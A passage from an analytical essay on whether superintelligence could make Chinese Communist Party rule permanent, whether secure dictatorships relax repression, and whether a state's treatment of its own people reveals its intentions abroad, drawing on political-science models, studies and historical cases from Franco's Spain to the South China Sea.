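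The errors could be worst in a crisis, when people behave in ways that have no precedent in the old records. The leaders might also be overconfident, because a precise-looking forecast from an expensive system is easier to believe than a nervous official. And if engineers feared punishment for a model that criticised the leadership's policies, they might train it to give ministers the same kind of evasive answers that Chinese chatbots give the public.

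More capable AI would solve part of this problem. It could check officials' reports against satellite images, electricity use and bank records, which are harder to falsify. It could infer opinions that people never state openly, as Amodei expects. It could also test people, for example by posing as a friend who complains about the government. The leadership could keep an uncensored model for itself. Xu adds that people hide less when repression is hard to see, so a government that made few visible arrests might get more honest data.

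A harder problem is that some of the information doesn't exist in any one person's head. Whether people join a protest depends on how many others do, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in the 1970s. Suppose that in a group of ten, the first person will protest alone, the second will join if one other person is protesting, the third if two are, and so on up to the tenth. All ten will protest. But if the second person waits for two others instead, the first protests alone and the other nine stay at home. The two groups are almost identical, so a very small error about one person would ruin the forecast.

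But a government might not need the forecast. If it could reliably stop the first person, it wouldn't matter what the other nine would have done. Better machines for using force would therefore make up for a lot of bad information, at least against popular revolt.

Bad information does not necessarily bring down a government. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise the countryside, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, and the state kept taking grain that people needed to eat. Tens of millions died in the resulting famine, but the Party stayed in power. Censored data is a strong reason to expect AI-assisted dictators to make terrible mistakes, but a weaker reason to expect them to fall, unless the mistake concerns a foreign war, a rival in the leadership or the AI itself.

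### Longer rule and permanent rule

None of the studies can show whether surveillance makes authoritarian rule permanent. Xu's longest dataset covers 14 years, and Frantz and colleagues' covers 17. Even a much better study over such periods could show only that surveillance lowered the risk of collapse during those years.

Any constant yearly risk of falling, however small, ends a regime eventually. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a century, but less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving for five centuries. Permanent rule is likely only if the risk keeps shrinking. If it began at 1 per cent a year and halved every decade, the regime would have about an 82 per cent chance of never falling.

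Over the first 17 years these two regimes would be almost impossible to tell apart, since the first would have an 84 per cent chance of surviving and the second 87 per cent. Whether the risk would keep falling depends on what superintelligence could do about succession, rival states and its own reliability, and we can't learn that from data on facial recognition. An AI that kept improving its own defences might keep reducing the risk, but it would have to do so under leaders who have not been born yet and after any wars or technical failures.

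## Would rulers made secure by superintelligence relax their control?

If the Party represses people because it fears losing power, a Party that could not lose power might leave them alone more often. A small protest worries officials today because others might join it. If superintelligence made revolt hopeless, and everyone knew this, leaders could safely ignore protests. Small drones could stop anyone who attempted serious violence, so the state would have less reason to lock people up for what they might do. It could then tolerate most speech and private activity and forbid little more than armed rebellion.

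This would still be a dictatorship, but a much milder one than China has now. One reason for doubt is that firmly established dictatorships don't seem to have relaxed often. The argument also applies only to controls that rulers impose out of fear. The Party limits children's gaming for paternalistic reasons, and a secure Party could enforce its ideas about how people should live more thoroughly.

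### Two kinds of dictator

*The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (Wintrobe 1990) presents an economic model of when dictators relax their control. It describes two extreme types. A "tinpot" dictator wants to spend as little as possible on staying in office and enjoy his palaces and Swiss bank accounts. A "totalitarian" one wants as much power over the population as he can get. A later book chapter with the same title (Wintrobe 1998) gives Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines as an example of the first type, and communist dictatorships and Nazi Germany as examples of the second.

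Both types stay in power through a mixture of repression and loyalty. A ruler can build loyalty by handing out jobs and favours, and people also tend to be more loyal when the economy does well. A little repression makes people more loyal because it becomes riskier to deal with the opposition, but a lot makes them less loyal because they expect to suffer whatever they do.

Islam and Winer (2001), in *Tinpots, Totalitarians (and Democrats)*, set the model out formally. Power is a function of loyalty (*L*) and repression (*R*):

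*power = B(L, R)*

More of either increases power, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The tinpot spends as little as he can while keeping *B* at the minimum he needs to survive. The totalitarian keeps adding repression until one more unit would lose him as much power, through lost loyalty, as it would gain him directly:

*B<sub>R</sub> + B<sub>L</sub> × L<sub>R</sub> = 0*

Here *B<sub>R</sub>* is the power gained directly from one more unit of repression, *B<sub>L</sub>* is the power gained from one more unit of loyalty, and *L<sub>R</sub>* is the change in loyalty from one more unit of repression. *L<sub>R</sub>* is negative at the level of repression where the totalitarian stops, so he always reaches the point where more repression makes people less loyal.

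An example with invented numbers shows why the two types react differently to the same economic boom. Suppose power equals repression multiplied by loyalty, and loyalty equals 10 minus repression. (This leaves out the range in which a little repression increases loyalty.) The tinpot needs 24 units of power to survive. He could get them with either 4 or 6 units of repression, and chooses 4 because it costs less. The totalitarian chooses 5, which gives him the maximum power, 25 units. Then the boom makes people more loyal, so loyalty equals 14 minus repression.

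| Ruler | Repression before | Power before | Repression after | Power after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinpot | 4 | 24 | 2 | 24 |
| Totalitarian | 5 | 25 | 7 | 49 |

The tinpot halves his repression because he can now survive with less, while the totalitarian increases his because he can now survive more people resenting him. Before the boom the two looked almost the same, so an outsider who knew only how much each repressed could not have predicted which would relax.

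Besides making a ruler safer, superintelligence would have other effects that make him less likely to relax control. The tinpot cuts repression because it costs money, but if AI made surveillance and policing almost free, he would save very little by cutting them. The totalitarian limits repression because he needs loyalty, and he would lose that reason if machines replaced loyal soldiers and officials. If machines in the example supplied 10 units of loyalty however badly he treated people, his power would be ten times his repression, and he could always get more power by repressing more. In reality there is presumably a limit, since a ruler who already has complete power gains nothing from further repression. The model doesn't cover what he would do then.

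Islam and Winer tested the model on 128 countries from 1967 to 1992, using Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties. They treated the non-democracies with the worst ratings in 1988 as totalitarian and the rest as tinpots. In the totalitarian countries, economic growth generally went with less freedom, as the model predicts. Tinpots tended to reduce freedom when their economies shrank, as the model also predicts. But they showed no clear sign of relaxing control when their economies grew, and in some estimates they became more repressive.

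That result counts against the argument that security brings relaxation, which depends on rulers relaxing when things go well. But the test is rough, because Islam and Winer sorted countries by the same ratings they were trying to explain, and economic growth is a poor measure of how secure a ruler feels.

It is also unclear which type the Party resembles. Wintrobe's classification would make it totalitarian, at least under Mao, but the Party gave up a great deal of control in the 1980s. His two types also don't quite match the insecurity and appetite explanations. In *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*, Wintrobe (2001) argues that every dictator is insecure because he can't know how much support he has. A totalitarian could therefore be both insecure and greedy for power, and might keep repressing after the danger had passed because he didn't believe it had.

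### What secure dictatorships have done

No past ruler has been as secure as superintelligence might make one, but some have come closer than others. The Soviet Union, Spain, Taiwan, Singapore and North Korea all had governments that stayed in power for decades and, at some point, had crushed or absorbed every organised rival at home. These cases include both relaxation and tightening, so they can't show how often secure rulers relax, but they can show whether rulers were secure before they relaxed or tightened control.

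Francisco Franco's dictatorship in Spain relaxed some controls after it became more secure. Franco won the civil war in 1939 and had tens of thousands of opponents executed. By the mid-1950s his forces had defeated the remaining guerrillas, the United States had signed an agreement for military bases, and Spain had joined the United Nations. In 1966 a new press law ended routine censorship before publication, and the following year Protestants gained more freedom to worship. When strikes and Basque separatist attacks increased, the government became harsher again. It executed five militants in September 1975, two months before Franco died. This is roughly what we would expect if insecurity drives repression, though Franco had been fairly secure for a decade before the press law. Spain also wanted tourists, trade and closer ties with Western Europe, which gave it other reasons to relax.

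Taiwan went much further. Its ruling party, the Kuomintang, imposed martial law in 1949 and imprisoned or killed thousands of suspected opponents. It lifted martial law in 1987 and later allowed fully competitive elections. *The Strength to Concede* (Slater and Wong, 2013) argues that strong ruling parties sometimes accept democracy because they want to keep ruling and may not need a dictatorship to do it. The Kuomintang expected to win elections, and it won the first direct presidential election in 1996. It lost the presidency in 2000 and handed over power.

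But the Kuomintang was also under pressure. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, mentions growing demands for reform and a stronger Taiwanese nationalist opposition. The United States had stopped recognising Taiwan's government in 1979, which made good relations with American politicians more important. The party was therefore confident at home but less secure abroad. Slater and Wong, writing in The American Prospect (2012), put South Korea and Indonesia in the same group, but this is harder to accept. South Korea's rulers agreed to direct presidential elections in 1987 after weeks of mass protest, and Indonesia's long-time dictator, Suharto, resigned in 1998 amid riots and economic collapse.

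Slater and Wong's *From Development to Democracy* later applied the theory to more of Asia, and its main condition is that rulers are confident of both victory and stability. If the theory is right, a more confident Party might allow more freedom. But what mattered in Taiwan was the ruling party's confidence that voters would choose it. Superintelligence could keep the Party secure even if most people hated it, and the Party would then have no reason to expect to win an election or to hold one.

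The Soviet Union relaxed for a different reason. Joseph Stalin had killed many of his own colleagues, and after he died in March 1953, the survivors wanted to make sure that nobody could do the same to them. They released more than a million prisoners within months. They also arrested the head of the secret police, Lavrentiy Beria, and had him shot. Stalin himself had kept up the repression, even though by the early 1950s the Soviet Union had defeated Germany and built an atomic bomb, and he had no organised rival. When he died, the country's camps and labour colonies held about 2.5 million people, and he seemed to be preparing another purge.

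Greater security therefore did not lead Stalin to relax his control. His successors relaxed it after he died, largely because they feared one another. A leader with an automated army could stop his colleagues from protecting themselves in this way. The next general relaxation, under Mikhail Gorbachev in the late 1980s, ended with the collapse of the Soviet state. According to Times Higher Education's *Purge to succeed*, Wintrobe argues that the Shah of Iran, who fell in a revolution in 1979, made the mistake of relaxing repression as the economy got worse. Leaders who remember such cases might hesitate to relax control even when it was safe.

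Singapore's People's Action Party, which has governed since 1959, became secure without giving up much political control. In 1963 the authorities arrested more than 100 left-wing opponents and activists. From 1968 to 1981 the party held every seat in parliament, and during those years it tightened its control over newspapers. In 1987, when the party still held nearly every seat, the government detained 22 people without trial over an alleged Marxist plot, for which it never produced convincing evidence.

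Singapore's government has since used milder methods. For example, it allows citizens to protest without a police permit in one park, but a 2019 law lets ministers order corrections to online statements they consider false. Less visible repression is not always weaker. According to an article published by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, an American foundation, many modern autocrats have found subtler ways to control people without relaxing that control, while China's rulers have digitised the older model based on fear.

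In North Korea, control increased after the ruler became more secure. Kim Il Sung had removed his main rivals by the late 1960s, and he then built one of the most controlled societies in history. *The Logic of the North Korean Dictatorship* (Wintrobe, 2011) describes how officials first sorted citizens into "core", "wavering" and "hostile" groups by family background, then expanded the scheme to 51 groups, of which 29 were hostile. *The Mystery of North Korea* (Lankov) says the system began to break down after 30 to 35 years. Control loosened during the famine of the 1990s because the state had become weaker. It could no longer feed people, who survived by trading in markets that officials could not fully control.

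This looks like Wintrobe's totalitarian ruler, who represses less when the economy does badly. But Wintrobe himself says that in the 1990s Kim Jong Il, Kim Il Sung's son, gave the army a much larger role to protect the regime from threats at home. That sounds more like a ruler struggling to keep the minimum power he needs.

The Wilson Center, an American research institute, points out that no revolution or coup has removed North Korea's Kim family in three generations. Kim Jong Un nevertheless had his uncle executed in 2013, and a 2020 law allows the death penalty for distributing South Korean films. The family may never have felt safe, because it faces a much richer Korean democracy across the border. North Korea is therefore good evidence that a long-lived dictatorship need not relax, but weaker evidence about how a ruler who feared nobody would behave.

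Spain supports the argument fairly well, and Taiwan supports it in part. In the other three countries, rulers gained security without a general relaxation, and in North Korea they used it to tighten control. Security seems to allow rulers to relax control without making them want to. Even in Spain and Taiwan, rulers first made themselves safe during a period of severe repression, and people then waited decades for relaxation. A frightened Party with superintelligence would probably also become harsher before it became milder, because it would first have to eliminate the threats it feared.

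### Rulers who do not need their people

Dictators have practical reasons to treat people tolerably well. They need workers, taxpayers, engineers and soldiers, and people work better when they are healthy, educated and reasonably free to move around. The economist Mancur Olson compared a settled dictator to a bandit who stops raiding villages and taxes them instead, which gives him a reason to help them prosper. If AI did nearly all the work and robots did the fighting, the ruler would lose that reason. Some of the motives behind relaxation in Spain and Taiwan, such as tourism, trade and winning elections, would also matter less.

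Rulers with income from outside the ordinary economy are the closest existing comparison. Persuasion's *Why North Korea Survives* explains that money from abroad, such as from arms sales to Russia, goes to the leadership, which can use it to buy its supporters' loyalty. A government that owned most of the country's AI could pay its supporters in a similar way and neglect everyone else.

Rulers who do not depend on their citizens may still treat them generously. Qatar's ruling family relies far more on gas revenue than on its citizens' taxes, yet it gives them free education, health care and well-paid public jobs. Equatorial Guinea also became rich from oil, but its ruling family kept much of the money while most people stayed poor. Superintelligence could make generosity much easier, so a ruler might provide for everyone out of goodwill or a wish to be admired. Qatar is a somewhat doubtful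 precedent, though, because its rulers still have reasons to keep their citizens content.

In a model by Larcom, Sarr and Willems (2014), the more wrong a ruler has already done, the more use he has for repression, presumably because he would have more to fear if he lost power. Some rulers therefore stay moderate while others become tyrants. Tyranny is more likely when a ruler has more money he can divert, for instance from foreign aid. Superintelligence might reduce Chinese leaders' use for repression by freeing them from the fear of being punished for Xinjiang, but it might also make tyranny more likely by giving them enormous wealth that they did not have to share.

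### Freedom the ruler can take back

If the hopeful argument is right, people in China could one day criticise the government, practise any religion and organise clubs without asking permission, but only for as long as the leadership allowed it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes still isn't free, because the slave depends on the master's goodwill. A citizen who knew the government could silence her at any moment might be careful not to annoy it. And if her criticism could never change anything, she would have much less reason to speak.

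China has seen such a reversal before. During the Hundred Flowers campaign of 1956 and 1957, Mao encouraged people to criticise the Party. Within weeks of the criticism peaking, he turned on the critics, and the Party labelled more than half a million people "rightists". Many lost their jobs or went to labour camps. A government with superintelligence could record everything people said during a tolerant period, and a later leader could punish them for it. Knowing this, some people would keep quiet even if the current leader sincerely wanted them to speak.

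In Taiwan, by contrast, freedom became more secure once the opposition could win power and use it to protect itself. An entrenched Party could allow the kind of free speech Taiwan had in the 1990s, but it could not allow a change of government like Taiwan's in 2000 without giving up its entrenchment.

If the Party represses people because it feels insecure, life under a permanently secure Party might be less frightening than the worst forecasts suggest, especially for people who never wanted to challenge it. This is only modest reassurance, because the historical cases are mixed and superintelligence would remove some of the reasons rulers have had to relax. It also doesn't weaken the prediction that the Party's rule would be permanent. Mild rule might even last longer, because fewer people would feel strongly enough to resist it, and nobody could remove the Party's leaders if they later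 became cruel.

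## Does a state's treatment of its own people reveal its intentions abroad?

Most of the evidence that race proponents offer concerns people in China or people who have left it. To predict what the Party would do to other countries, they need a rule that connects a government's conduct at home with its conduct abroad. Nathan Robinson, editor of the American magazine Current Affairs, thinks there is no such rule. In *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, his reply in the magazine to Amodei's January essay, he writes that being authoritarian is "an internal characteristic of countries" and does not make a country a threat to others. He would ask instead whether the country is aggressive.

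Scholars of international relations have argued about this for decades because mistakes in either direction are dangerous. If a rival only wants to be safe, arming against it may frighten it into arming too, which leaves both sides worse off. This is called the security dilemma. But if the rival wants conquest, failing to arm may invite an attack.

### Why intentions are hard to read

Leaders' intentions are private. A satellite can photograph missile silos but not plans, and even a stolen document shows only what somebody wrote down. Leaders also have reasons to lie, since a government preparing an attack will usually claim to want peace, just as a peaceful government would. Intentions also change, so a spy who read every German cabinet paper in 1928 would not have learned what Hitler would do ten years later.

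A government's statements about its intentions are weak evidence of what it will do. In September 2015, Xi Jinping appeared with Barack Obama at the White House and said China had no intention of militarising the Spratly Islands, reefs and islets in the South China Sea. By 2018, China had reportedly put missiles on three of them. Xi may have been lying, or he may have changed his mind. Chinese officials also claimed that defensive equipment didn't count as militarisation. In any case, Xi gave up nothing by making the statement.

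A costly signal is an action that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by taking. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A Soviet leader planning to attack Western Europe would have needed those tanks.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to any leader, because it brings trade and lower military spending. Withdrawing the tanks costs a peaceful leader 4, because he loses some protection, but it costs an aggressive leader 15, because he also has to give up his war. Only the peaceful leader comes out ahead, so foreigners who see the tanks leave can infer which kind of leader they face. In general, a signal separates the two when:

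*cost to a peaceful state < value of being trusted < cost to an aggressive state*

A speech fails this test because either leader can give one and lose almost nothing. A signal also fails if even the peaceful leader would lose too much by sending it. If withdrawing the tanks would expose him to invasion, he will keep them and look just like the aggressive leader. This is one reason two peaceful states that fear each other may struggle to prove they are peaceful.

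### What abuse of the weak might reveal

In *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997), the political scientist Andrew Kydd suggested that a state's treatment of the weak also helps to show whether it is greedy or only wants security. A state may arm against a strong rival out of either fear or greed, so its weapons are weak evidence of its motives. Fear is a much less likely reason for abusing a small minority or a weak neighbour. The state could abuse such people at little risk, so if it leaves them alone, it probably doesn't want to abuse them.

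Xinjiang looks very bad for the Party on this test, because the Uyghurs have no army and no foreign government was likely to fight for them. But the test only works if the government considers its victims harmless, and the Party's leaders probably did see Uyghur militancy and separatism as threats. If so, the camps show how the Party treats people it both fears and can overpower. That should worry any country that might one day be in the same position, but it isn't evidence that the Party wants to conquer other countries.

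The other half of Kydd's test is how a state treats weak neighbours, and China's record there is milder. Mongolia is a democracy of about 3.5 million people with valuable minerals, and China's last imperial dynasty ruled it until 1911. The Party recognises Mongolia's independence and doesn't threaten to annex it, though Russia's interest in the country may be part of the reason. But when the Dalai Lama visited in 2016, China suspended talks on a loan and charged new fees on goods crossing the border. Within weeks, Mongolia's foreign minister said the government would not let the Dalai Lama come again.

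In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Rosato (2014) argues that neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. He applies this to China and the United States in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a Belfer Center policy brief based on the article. He argues that because great powers can't be confident that their peers are peaceful, they strengthen their forces and alliances, which can lead to arms races, crises and possibly war.

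If Rosato is right, race proponents can't infer from Xinjiang that the Party wants to dominate other countries, and Robinson can't be confident that it doesn't. The two governments would probably compete whatever the Party intends.

Four scholars replied to Rosato in an exchange of letters, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2015). All four had built theories on the assumption that states can learn something about one another. Kydd, in his work on trust, treats Gorbachev's concessions as signals that changed American minds for good reason. In Charles Glaser's theory, a state has to weigh the danger of trusting a hostile rival against the danger of provoking a peaceful one. Even modest evidence can change that balance, so the state doesn't need certainty.

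Of the other two, Mark Haas argues that leaders feel more threatened by governments whose political beliefs are further from their own, and John Owen argues that liberal democracies trust one another because they recognise each other as liberal. Both theories are mainly about how leaders perceive other states, so they could explain why Americans fear the Party even if that fear were mistaken.

In a later book, Rosato examines five relationships in which great powers supposedly trusted each other, including Britain and America around 1900 and America and the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War. He finds that they remained suspicious and kept competing for advantage. But the governments' uncertainty doesn't show that the evidence was worthless. Britain became confident enough to reduce its forces in the Americas, and it was right.

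Rosato asks whether a great power can be confident about another's intentions, which is a high standard. A forecast can be useful even if it is less certain than that. Someone might think there is a 20 per cent chance that the Party would try to dominate other countries, then raise that estimate to 30 per cent because of the repression in Xinjiang. They would still think such an attempt unlikely, but they might reasonably support more precautions.

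### Which clues do observers notice?

Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), distinguished between signals, which a state sends deliberately, and indices, which observers trust because they don't think the state is staging them. Repression at home is an index, since the Party tried to hide the camps in Xinjiang and so can't have built them to impress foreigners. But observers still have to decide what an index indicates, and Jervis showed in later work that they tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe.

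In May 1956, the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, said he would rather have the soldiers standing guard than making atomic bombs. He would presumably have taken an increase as a bad sign too, so no change in the size of the Soviet forces would have reassured him.

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) compares how British officials judged Nazi Germany with how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Political leaders relied heavily on their own theories and on impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies concentrated on the rival's military capabilities. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word, but Hitler occupied Prague six months later.

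People who argue about China and AI are similarly selective. Amodei stresses the surveillance state in his January essay, Bessent stresses the balance of power, and Robinson stresses who has started wars. Each indicator is relevant, but each favours the conclusion of the person who chose it.

Jervis also found that people see more planning and coordination in a rival's behaviour than there is. The writer Richard Hanania criticises Aschenbrenner for this, arguing that China often acts out of habit and imitation instead of pursuing a single national goal. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison after he created the first gene-edited babies, though some Westerners had expected China to use genetic engineering to get ahead. Hanania also worries that predicting conflict could help cause it. Chinese leaders pay attention to American ideas, so if Washington treats AI mainly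 as a weapon in an unavoidable conflict, Beijing may come to do the same.

### Do governments that abuse rights fight more?

Several statistical studies have tested whether governments that mistreat their own people are more violent abroad. Most use records of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Few of these disputes become wars.

Caprioli and Trumbore (2003), in *Ethnic Discrimination and Interstate Violence*, come closest to testing Kydd's idea about minorities. They found that among states already in a dispute, those that discriminated more against ethnic minorities tended to be more hostile and were more likely to use force first. In *Human Rights Rogues in Interstate Disputes, 1980–2001* (2006), they combined ethnic discrimination, gender discrimination and abuses such as torture into one index. States with bad scores were more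 likely to get into disputes, including violent ones.

*The Human Rights Peace* (Sobek, Abouharb and Ingram, 2006) examined all pairs of states and found that conflict was less likely when both respected human rights, even after accounting for democracy and its effect on rights. This makes it less likely that repression appears to matter only because dictatorships fight more.

The largest reported effect is on territorial claims. Mitchell and Trumbore (2014), in *Rogue states and territorial disputes*, found that a bad human rights record increased the chance that a state would claim another's territory by as much as 500 per cent. But new territorial claims are rare, so even a chance six times as high can be low. If, to use an invented figure, a state with a good record had a 1 in 500 chance of making a claim against a particular country in a given year, a state with a very bad record would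 have a 6 in 500 chance. It would still make no claim against that country in almost 99 years out of 100.

The studies are reasonable evidence that abuse at home is correlated with conflict abroad, but weaker evidence that the abuse reveals a state's motives in those conflicts. A state also counts as involved in a dispute when another state attacks it, and a terrible human rights record can be part of the reason for the attack, as it was when NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999. Governments also tend to repress more when they face a foreign threat, so conflict may cause some of the abuse.

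*Shared Human Rights Norms and Military Conflict* (Peterson and Graham, 2011) found that from 1981 to 2001, states were most likely to start conflicts when one state in a pair respected human rights and the other didn't. Pairs that both respected rights were the most peaceful, but pairs of abusers were also fairly peaceful. So the risk seems to depend on the difference between two governments as well as on how badly either behaves. This suggests a higher risk of conflict between China and the United States, but it doesn't show which of them would start one.

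Alliances and shared interests could explain part of the pattern. About half the period these studies cover fell within the Cold War, when many states that respected rights were US allies with little reason to fight one another. In *Preferences and the Democratic Peace*, Gartzke (2000) reanalysed earlier work on why democracies rarely fight each other. He found that similar preferences, which researchers usually infer from United Nations votes, strongly predicted peace, while the effect of democracy depended on how he set up the analysis. He didn't test human rights records, but the same problem could affect the studies that did.

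These studies are also not fully independent of one another, because they cover much the same years and Trumbore worked on several of them. The political scientist Charli Carpenter warns in *The Constructivist Peace* (Duck of Minerva, 2012) that they measure human rights in different and imperfect ways. According to *The challenge of human rights for peace research* (2017), human rights lawyers treat the link between rights and peace as almost self-evident, while peace researchers still consider it an open question.

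### Repression without conquest, and conquest without repression

In *Human Rights and National Security*, the lawyer William Burke-White (2004) uses history to argue for the rule. He examined the major wars since 1990 and asked how each aggressor treated its own people. He names eight governments with bad records, including Iraq, which invaded Kuwait in 1990, and Rwanda and Uganda, which sent troops into Congo. He accepts that there were too few wars to prove a correlation. He also counts the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 as aggression, which fits poorly with his view that states with decent records rarely attack anyone.

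The bigger problem is that he starts with wars and then looks at whether the aggressors were repressive. Even if all of them were, it wouldn't follow that a repressive state is likely to start a war. Freedom House rated roughly 50 countries "not free" in a typical year of the 1990s, and most of them did not invade another country.

Some of the harshest governments went decades without invading another country. Myanmar's generals ruled from 1962 to 2011, fought long wars against ethnic minorities and killed thousands of protesters in 1988, but they never invaded a neighbour. Enver Hoxha, the communist ruler of Albania, imprisoned or executed thousands of people and built bunkers across the country to defend against an invasion, but he never invaded a neighbour either. Both countries were too weak to conquer much, however, so their restraint is weak evidence of what a repressive government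 would do with overwhelming power.

Some powerful states that seized territory abroad were brutal at home, including Nazi Germany, imperial Japan and Stalin's Soviet Union. Others allowed much more freedom at home. Britain's Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 while British forces were conquering large parts of Asia and Africa. France's Third Republic held elections with universal male suffrage and took over Indochina, Madagascar and much of West Africa. The United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898, then fought a war against Filipinos who wanted independence.

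Kydd's focus on weak minorities is a better guide here than simply dividing states into democracies and dictatorships. In 1898 American states in the South were taking the vote away from Black citizens, and the federal government had forced Native Americans onto reservations. France governed Algeria's Muslims under separate, harsher laws. Someone who looked at how these countries treated people without power would have had some warning. But nearly every great power then mistreated such people, so the warning would not have shown which was most likely to expand.

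### Taiwan and the South China Sea

Even if Robinson is right that repression at home doesn't make a country dangerous, China might still be aggressive by his own test. His essay lists many American uses of force but mentions neither Taiwan nor the South China Sea, where the evidence against China is strongest.

China passed a law in 2005 that authorises "non-peaceful means" against Taiwan if the island secedes or if peaceful unification becomes impossible. In August 2022, China fired missiles into the waters around the island after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. Taiwan's defence ministry counted about 380 Chinese military flights into its air defence identification zone in 2020 and more than 3,000 in 2024. That zone extends well beyond Taiwan's airspace, so the flights were generally legal, but they wear down Taiwan's air force and make a real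 attack harder to spot.

The Party considers Taiwan a domestic matter, so Robinson's distinction between internal and external conduct does not hold there. If China took the island, people who now elect their own government would come under the Party's police and courts. The Party's treatment of people in China is direct evidence of how it could treat them, whatever it implies for the rest of the world.

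China claims rights over most of the South China Sea, within a line that runs close to the coasts of Vietnam, Malaysia and the Philippines. It took the western Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in 1974, and in 1988 its navy killed 64 Vietnamese sailors and soldiers in a clash over a reef in the Spratlys. From late 2013 it built about 1,300 hectares of artificial land on reefs there. An international tribunal ruled in 2016 that China's claim to historic rights within the line had no legal basis, but China rejected the ruling. In June 2024 Chinese coast guard officers with knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats near a disputed shoal, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb.

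This conduct is clearly aggressive in Robinson's sense, because it threatens people beyond China's borders. But it has mostly stayed below the level of war, and it concerns places that Chinese governments claimed long before Xi. China's last major war was its 1979 invasion of Vietnam, and it withdrew after about a month.

China has also given up a good deal of territory it claimed. The political scientist Taylor Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes between 1949 and the mid-2000s. China offered compromises in 17 of them and used force in six. It settled its dispute with Tajikistan for about 1,000 of the 28,000 square kilometres it had claimed. Fravel found that China often compromised when the Party faced unrest in border regions, including Tibet and Xinjiang, because it wanted its neighbours' help in controlling those regions. In those cases, unrest at home made China tougher on its own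 minorities and more accommodating towards other states, the opposite of what the rule predicts.

The compromises mostly concerned remote land borders. China has been far less flexible over Taiwan and the disputed islands, which matter more to its leaders. This record suggests that China's demands depend heavily on which territory is in dispute, and a label such as "aggressive" is too general to capture this.

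### A world safe for autocracy

Jessica Chen Weiss, an American political scientist, gives an account of China's aims that covers both its repression and its caution. In *A World Safe for Autocracy?*, a 2019 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, she argues that Beijing wants a world in which its own political system is secure, and isn't trying to spread that system or overthrow democracy elsewhere. It therefore resists international pressure over human rights, supports the idea that governments shouldn't interfere in one another's affairs, and works with dictators and democrats alike. This helps other autocrats, but she sees that largely as a side effect.

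Weiss's view fits the insecurity explanation, since she sees fear for the Party's rule as a main reason for what China does abroad. It also fits the Party's pursuit of critics overseas, most of whom have some tie to China. If she is right, the Party would have little reason to govern Brazil or Kenya, even with superintelligence.

But Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, argues in *The Long Game* (2021) that Party documents and speeches show a long-standing strategy to displace the United States, first in Asia and then as the leading world power. Displacing the United States is still much less than ruling other countries, so he and Weiss disagree less about conquest than it might seem. But a leading power that disliked democracy could change the rules that other countries live by.

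A wish for safety could also lead to very large demands. To feel secure, the Party might want to stop foreign broadcasts in Chinese, shut down exile groups, break up American alliances in Asia and prevent any other country from building superintelligence. Preventing rival superintelligence could require inspecting or sabotaging every advanced datacentre worldwide. A government might do all this without wanting an empire, but race proponents could reasonably say that the people affected wouldn't care much about the motive.

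### The same test for the United States

Robinson says the United States is a greater threat to other countries than China, and America certainly has a longer record of using force. It helped overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, fought in Vietnam and invaded Iraq. Robinson also cites recent cases, including the killing of suspected drug smugglers in the Caribbean, the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threat to take Greenland. Someone who judged America only by the freedom of its citizens would have predicted few of these. Kydd's test of how a state treats the weak would have predicted more of them, and the Quincy Institute's *Peace vs. Human Rights* (2023) notes that Washington condemns abuses in Cuba while running an indefinite detention camp there. But America has also had far more opportunity to use force, because it has bases around the world and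 has had the strongest navy since 1945. Counting wars therefore can't show whether China would have used less force with the same power. Nor does it support Robinson's claim that China is "far more rational and trustworthy", because he is asking readers to trust China's intentions on the same kind of evidence that he thinks should make them distrust America's.

### What a large gain in power changes

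A state's present behaviour depends on what it wants and on what it can get without unacceptable losses. Superintelligence could greatly change those losses. Suppose two governments would each like to take a neighbouring island. It is worth 20 to the first and 60 to the second, but a war would bring losses of 100, so neither invades. Outsiders see two equally restrained governments and can infer only that the island is worth less than 100 to each. If new weapons reduce the losses to 40, the second government will invade, and if they reduce them to 10, both will.

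China's avoidance of major wars since 1979 is only mildly reassuring, because for most of that time its leaders had to expect that an attack on Taiwan might fail, bring in the United States and wreck the economy. Their restraint could reflect a sincere preference for peace or a plan to wait until the risks were lower.

Past aggression is a poor guide to a state's future intentions for a similar reason: the state may have attacked out of fear. China entered the Korean War in 1950 as American-led forces approached its border. If no army could threaten China, it would no longer have that reason to fight. Greater power makes both hopeful and fearful forecasts less reliable, and it may also change what leaders want. The United States annexed the Philippines after its navy sank the Spanish fleet in Manila Bay, though few Americans had thought of ruling the islands before the battle.

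The closest precedent for a sudden lead in military technology is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war while the monopoly lasted. President Harry Truman didn't do so, and in 1946 the United States gave the Philippines independence. This shows a state with such a lead won't necessarily use it for conquest. But the United States was a democracy tired of war, and its lead was much smaller than the one Aschenbrenner expects from superintelligence, because it had few bombs at first and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in reply.

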